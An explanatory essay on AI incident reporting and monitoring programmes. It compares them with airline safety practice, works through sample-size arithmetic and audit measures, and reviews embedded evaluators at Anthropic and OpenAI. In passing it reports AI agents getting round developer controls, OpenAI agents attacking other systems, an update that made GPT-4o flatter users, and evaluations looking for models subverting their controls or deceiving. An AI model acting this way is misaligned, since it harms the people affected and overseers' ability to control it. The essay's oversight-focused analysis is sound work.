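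California may lower its threshold for reporting incidents. A state report published on 16 November recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but legislators would have to pass a new law. LawAI's more precise proposal would have developers report certain observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or attacking another system on its own, whether or not harm followed. This would work better than the present test because a harness can log an unauthorised login but not an increase in catastrophic risk.

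### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief on incident reporting recommends seven changes to state and EU rules. All of them have costs.

| Recommendation | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Trivial reports could bury the serious ones |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Companies might test their models less severely |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would see trade secrets, and few people have the skills |
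| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent acted | An agent using a stolen password would still look like the password's owner |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Longer storage exposes more users' conversations to thieves and lawyers |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies could escape penalties they deserve |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Details of a failure could help attackers, and regulators may be unable to judge a fix |

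The objection to reporting near misses is mostly about volume. If a developer's agents carry out 50 million tasks a day and try something forbidden in 3 of every 10,000, its safeguards will block 15,000 attempts a day. No regulator could read that many reports. The developer could instead send monthly counts of blocked attempts and individually describe only those that got past at least one safeguard. Airlines do much the same with exceedances, counting all of them but contacting the crew about only a few.

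The worry that mandatory reporting will discourage testing is harder to answer. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to assess less. LawAI therefore proposes adding a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The law could also exempt bad behaviour that stayed inside a test, so that companies need not report every successful attempt to provoke it.

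Investigators may not be very independent if the developer chooses them. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous, who works at METR, as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's November report suggests that the state could assign auditors instead.

California's attorney general also sued OpenAI that month over its agents' attacks. The suit might make other developers hesitate to report a borderline near miss to the state, particularly since SB 53 offers nothing like the protection from enforcement that airlines have. LawAI suggests a mild form of such protection for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

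The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues that SB 53's existing disclosure duties are a heavy burden on companies and could reveal trade secrets or vulnerabilities. LawAI recommends confidential alerts to developers whose systems have the same weakness. These would avoid much of this problem, since the objection is to published reports.

GovAI's last recommendation comes closest to the quarterly meetings between airlines and the FAA. It also most needs a regulator with technical staff, because somebody has to judge whether a developer's explanation of its fix makes sense.

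### Why incident reports are not monitoring

Even if governments adopted all seven recommendations, they would receive lists of incidents. Suppose a regulator gets four reports in 2027 and eight in 2028. If AI agents carried out three times as many tasks in the second year, the rate of reported incidents fell by a third. If the number of tasks stayed the same but developers searched their logs more carefully, the actual rate may not have changed. A developer that never searches its logs will report nothing and seem to have the best record.

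Incident reports also leave out ordinary use, which investigators need for comparison. OpenAI could link its agents' messages to unsolved tasks only because it had a list of every task in the test, including those the agents never discussed. A report on only the discussed tasks would have shown that many were unsolved, but not whether that was unusual.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses for incident reports, including finding new risks and helping insurers estimate how much to charge. Finding new risks doesn't require a denominator, since one well-described case is enough to show that something is possible. But an insurer also needs to know how many customers had no incident.

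California already requires reports that could include the missing figures. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state could ask developers to include in that summary how many tasks their agents carried out, how many confirmed events of each kind they found, and how many tasks they checked at random. LawAI notes that developers decide what to assess, and that SB 53 does not authorise the office to share the summaries. The law would have to change before anyone could pool them.

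### Correcting every copy at once

Suppose an airline learns that its crews descend too late at one airport. It rewrites the procedure, briefs its pilots and adds the approach to their simulator sessions. The training may take months to reach everyone. In the meantime, the airline can find out whether it works by comparing crews who have had it with crews who have not, since both land at the same airport in the same weather. If the new procedure is a mistake, only some crews will have learned it before the airline notices.

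An AI developer can replace a hosted model for nearly all its users within days. Customers who have chosen to stay on an older version get the replacement only when they switch, and the developer cannot correct downloaded copies. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o the day after it found that an update flattered users.

A bad correction spreads just as quickly. After a software release that was supposed to improve Waymo's cars, they started driving past stopped school buses. If a new version of a model introduces a harmful error in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and users run 50 million tasks a day, the error will affect 5,000 tasks on the first day. Giving the new version to 1% of users first reduces this to about 50 tasks but delays the fix for everyone else, so the developer has to weigh the harm from the old fault against the chance of a new one.

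Retraining a model can also change behaviour unrelated to the fault. A model trained to stop demanding money from customers who have paid might become reluctant to chase those who haven't. A smaller correction is often safer. The maker of the invoice agent could have the harness check each demand against that morning's bank statement before sending the email. This leaves the model unchanged, so the maker can still compare its error rates before and after the fix.

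It may take a long time to tell whether a correction worked. The maker found 12 false demands in 40,000 tasks, or 3 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix had halved the rate, it would need about 157,000 tasks with the old version and as many with the new one. At 40,000 tasks a month, that is nearly four months on each version. The model's developer will probably have released another update by then, and the maker won't know whether the fix or the update changed the rate.

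If five makers of similar size pooled their findings, using the same definition of a false demand, their combined 200,000 tasks a month would be enough to assess a version in less than four weeks. The developer could also move only a random half of the makers' tasks to the new version, so that the old and new versions ran side by side for those weeks.

Airlines also have an inspector who asks whether a correction worked. California's November report proposes a more drastic power over AI. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate afterwards and update its guidance. That power would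 be for emergencies, so a maker whose agent wrongly demanded £4,200 from a few customers each month would still have no inspector asking whether it had fixed the fault.

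## Building and judging a substitute programme: three worked deployments

To check whether the maker had fixed that fault, an inspector would need counts of events, the definitions behind them, and a record of what the maker changed. An AI operator can produce these with a programme built from the parts airlines use, but how much of it works depends on the deployment. The three deployments below, which are hypothetical along with their numbers, are a bank's customer-service agent with four tools, a general chatbot with 300 million users, and an open-weight model that anyone can download.

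| | Bank's agent | General chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator records | Every message, tool call, result and handover to staff | Conversations and model version for 30 days, counts for years | Use of the developer's hosted copy before release, and nothing afterwards |
| Events that software can define exactly | Wrong account, wrong amount, a fifth tool | Few, mostly when the chatbot acts as an agent | Results of tests before release |
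| What people or models judge from samples | Explanations of fees and rules | Nearly everything else | Conversations from the hosted period |
| How the operator follows up outcomes | The bank's own ledger and complaints | Surveys a month later, and trials | Reports from outside |
| Who asks why | A contact person who can ring the customer | Investigators, who can question users who agreed to it | Anyone with the weights and the reporter's log |
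| Who sees the records | The bank's monitoring team, with counts for the model's developer | A few authorised staff, and auditors in part | Whoever runs the copy |
| What nobody watches | Customers who believe a wrong answer | Zero-retention customers, and harms users never mention | Nearly all use |

### A bank's agent with four tools

The bank's customers log in before they talk to the agent, so the harness can always identify the account involved. For each tool, software can detect at least one event by comparing entries in the bank's records, and the bank learns something about the outcome within a few weeks.

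| Tool | Event | Outcome the bank checks later |
|---|---|---|
| Show recent payments | The agent requests another customer's account | The customer rings about the same payment within a week |
| Freeze a card | The customer has not confirmed | The customer unfreezes the card within an hour |
| Open a dispute | The amount or date does not match the payment | Staff reject the dispute as wrongly filed |
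| Book a call with staff | The booking falls outside working hours | The call never takes place |

An attempt to use any other tool is also an event, even if the harness blocks it.

In the first month the agent has 40,000 conversations, and 300 customers unfreeze a card within an hour of the agent freezing it. An analyst reads those 300 logs, which takes her about two days. She discards 220 of them because the customer had found the card. In the other 80, the customer had written that the card was not working in a shop, the agent had asked, "Shall I secure it for you?", and the customer had said yes. The rule about confirmation never triggered, because all 80 had confirmed. A contact person at the bank rings ten of these customers and learns that they thought the bank would repair the card.

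The bank changes the harness so that a fixed message, "This will stop your card working at once", appears before any freeze. The next month the analyst finds nine such cases in a similar number of conversations. Because a blunter warning might put off people who need the freeze, she also counts customers who reported a lost card and then left it unfrozen.

The contact person acts as the gatekeeper for customers and for employees whose approvals appear in the log, and so should work outside the fraud and debt-collection departments.

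Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into layers that fit this case. Staff oversee the agent in real time when they take over difficult conversations. The analyst looks for patterns across conversations so that the bank can change the system, and a compliance officer enforces the law and the bank's contracts. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. The bank can avoid this by letting the analyst switch off a tool on her own authority. If she switched off the freeze tool, the agent could still pass customers to staff.

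Software can't tell whether the agent explained an overdraft fee correctly, so two employees each judge the same 300 random conversations every month. If they find no wrong explanations, the bank can say by the rule of three that fewer than 1% of conversations contain one. That could still mean nearly 400 conversations with a wrong explanation each month. If the employees find none for a year, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,200, provided the model has not changed during that time.

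The bank's arrangement comes close to flight data monitoring. The bank runs the agent, holds the records and can change the harness the same day. It can also check the agent against the bank's own ledger, which the agent did not write, much as an airline checks a crew's account against the instruments. It cannot retrain the model, so it sends the developer monthly counts and runs fixed test requests every night to detect model updates.

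The plan leaves out two of the six kinds of monitoring that Rao and colleagues describe. One is operational monitoring of whether the service stays up, which the bank's IT department probably does already. The other covers large-scale impacts, such as whether older customers now find it harder to reach a person, and perhaps nobody at the bank is responsible for that. The bank will also miss customers who get a plausible but wrong explanation of a fee, pay it and never mention it again.

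### A chatbot with 300 million users

The chatbot's users hold 500 million conversations a day on every subject, so few of the bank's exact events apply. The developer can still compare each new version of the model with the old one. If one kind of bad reply, such as telling someone with chest pain not to worry, appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, it appears in 50,000 a day. An update that doubled the rate would add another 50,000.

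To notice the doubling, the developer has to judge a random sample of conversations from each version. The number it needs from each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, *n* is about 235,000. So many conversations are necessary because so few contain the harm. The developer would expect about 24 bad replies in the old version's sample and 47 in the new one's, and the whole comparison rests on those 71 cases.

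A judge who makes mistakes needs more.

| Judge | Conversations needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 235,000 |
| Misses one bad reply in four | 314,000 |
| Wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 | 392,000 |
| Wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 million |
| Wrongly flags 1 in 100 | 16 million |

Traffic is sufficient, because 1% of users produce 5 million conversations a day, but judging the conversations takes a lot of labour. People reading 470,000 of them at three minutes each would need 23,500 hours, or about 14 years for one person. A model could read them all and flag some for people to review. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, the reviewers would get about 470 false flags and up to 70 real ones, which they could read in 27 hours. After they removed the false flags, the developer would again need 235,000 conversations from each version,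 or 314,000 if the model missed one bad reply in four. Airlines validate exceedances for much the same reason.

Missed cases can do more damage if the judge misses a larger share of them in one version than in the other. For example, the judge might catch 80% of the old version's bad replies, which are blunt, but only 40% of the new version's, which give the same advice in sympathetic language. If bad replies doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the judge would still count 0.8 in 10,000 for both versions. The developer can check for this by planting known bad replies written in each version's style.

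The sample should include no more than one conversation per user, since one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, and the judge should not know which version wrote the reply. A developer that tests 20 kinds of harm would expect about one of them to look different by chance. Setting a stricter threshold to prevent that raises the required sample to about 448,000 conversations from each version.

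Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a 10% rise in the rate of harm, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, would take about 16 million judged conversations from each version. Ten such updates in a row might each pass, but together they would multiply the rate by 2.6. The developer can guard against this by keeping one old version running for a small group of users and comparing every update with it as well as with the latest version.

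Outcome studies need fewer people when the outcome is common. If 5% of users regret a decision the chatbot helped with, and an update raises that to 6%, a survey a month later would need about 8,200 answers for each version to detect the increase. If one user in 20 replies, the developer has to ask about 163,000 people per version, a small share of this chatbot's users.

Most users never agreed to be contacted, so nobody can ring them as a gatekeeper rings a crew. The developer could invite users to join a panel whose members may be asked about their conversations. If 1% joined, the panel would have 3 million people, and running the judge over one day of their conversations would find several hundred people to ask. They would talk to researchers with no power over their accounts. Volunteers may use the chatbot differently from other users, so the panel would be better for learning why something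 happened than how often.

### An open-weight model

For a model that anyone can download, the developer can apply the methods used for the chatbot only during a staged release, while it still runs the model itself. It can also set a limit in advance for its tampering tests. For example, it might decide not to publish the weights if its own staff, given four weeks and £50,000 of computing, can fine-tune the model to give usable help with a biological weapon. This works like an exceedance, except that the developer checks it once and can't take the weights back once they are published. Staff who set the limit after seeing the result would be tempted to set it just above what they found.

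After release, the developer depends on reports from users. A useful report form would ask for the prompts, the settings, what happened, and the digital fingerprint of the model file. If the fingerprint matches that of the published file, the fault is probably in the original model or the reporter's software. If it doesn't, someone has altered the copy.

One advantage of open weights is that anyone can replay a fault, whereas normally only the developer can replay one in a hosted model. A university could replay the reporter's log 100 times on the same file and publish the result without asking permission. The developer could then add the case to its tests for the next model, since a new release may be the only way to get a correction to everyone.

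Reports can't supply a rate, however, and monthly counts from companies that host the model would cover only their own customers.

### Six tests of a monitoring programme

An auditor can judge all three programmes with the same six measures:

1. the share of use the programme covers
2. the share of planted test cases it catches
3. the time from an event to its discovery
4. the precision of its flags
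5. the share of confirmed events it has explained
6. the corrections it has shown to work

Coverage should be calculated from billing records where possible, because they count every request, including those whose text the developer never kept. If zero-retention customers send 30% of the chatbot's requests and the developer cannot examine them, coverage is at most 70%. A monitor that catches 90% of planted cases in the rest would then catch at most 63% of all harmful conversations, assuming harm is equally common in both parts. The bank's coverage would be close to 100%, and the open-weight developer's would be close to zero.

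The auditor should write the planted cases and hide them in ordinary traffic. A developer that writes its own will tend to plant the kinds of harm its monitor already looks for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that auditors should be able to set their own measures, not merely check the ones a company has picked. A hundred planted cases give only a rough estimate of the monitor's detection rate. If it catches 90, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

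Discovery time is measured from the event, not from the first alarm, and the auditor should ask for the longest delay as well as the typical one. A programme that searches little looks better than it should, because its figures leave out every event nobody has found. Anthropic's discovery in August of an incident from January would have made its record look worse, even though the search was an improvement. Planted cases avoid this problem because the auditor knows when each one happened.

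Precision means little unless the auditor also considers the catch rate. A monitor that raised one flag a month, on the most obvious case, might have a precision of 100%. The bank's check for quickly unfrozen cards had a precision of 27%, which was good enough because reading the flags took only two days.

An event counts as explained only when a replay or some other test supports the cause. Otherwise a team could clear its backlog by labelling every event "user error". The auditor could pick ten explanations at random and repeat the tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. It would be useful to know how many of the 80 incidents OpenAI found on its own, and for how many it could show the cause.

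To judge a correction, the auditor should ask for the event's rate before and after it, measured by the same definition, and ask whether any other event became more common. If the invoice agent's false demands fell from 12 to 6 in 40,000 tasks, that would be weak evidence that the correction worked, because chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly a quarter of the time.

The results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its software or its users change. They recommend stating the conditions each finding depends on and retiring the finding when those conditions no longer hold. Every figure above should therefore be labelled with a model version and a date.

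Developers have published parts of these measures, but there is no agreed set, and Rao and colleagues describe the field's best practices and methods as still at an early stage. Anthropic has published a false alarm rate for its jailbreak classifiers, and OpenAI's comparison of forecast and measured behaviour is relevant to whether corrections work. Both companies have given dates for particular incidents, so an outsider can work out how long discovery took. Neither publishes its coverage in its data retention terms, and OpenAI has no confident figure for how much its monitors miss. Waymo's recall report on the school buses may be the most complete example for a single fault.

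### What the embedded evaluators have done

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. In principle, these evaluators could run all six tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments or how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

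Anthropic moved first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR has no access to customer data, which protects users but prevents METR from reading the conversations in which ordinary failures would appear.

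METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, from an assessment that Anthropic says is separate from its September promise. After about 11 weeks with internal data and interviews, METR staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

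Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks. That is a reasonable defence for withholding details of how a company trains its models. It is much weaker for the six measures above, since a competitor learns nothing about training from the share of use that a monitor covers. Publishing a low catch rate for a particular kind of misuse might help attackers, so a company could fairly wait until it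 had fixed the weakness.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and ask whether such reasoning would be detectable (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to a further assessment of its monitors.
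- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Of these, METR's assessment of the monitors comes closest to planting test cases. All four had announced plans by late November, but they do not appear to have published findings from the new programme.

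Critics say the access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

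The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Under Apollo's publication rules, which he quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Unlike the gatekeeper arrangement at an airline, these rules give the company a say over what happens to an employee's account.

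Companies do have a case for restricting access. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on a developer's own premises and hardware reduces that risk without limiting what they may see.

The choice of what to assess matters more for anyone who wants the equivalent of flight data monitoring. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, which is sensible given that most of the summer's serious incidents happened there. But the two companies' arrangements barely cover use by ordinary customers. An auditor could start on that without reading anyone's conversations, by opening a few hundred ordinary accounts and planting test cases through them. The developer would then have to disclose only which cases its monitors had flagged,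 and when.
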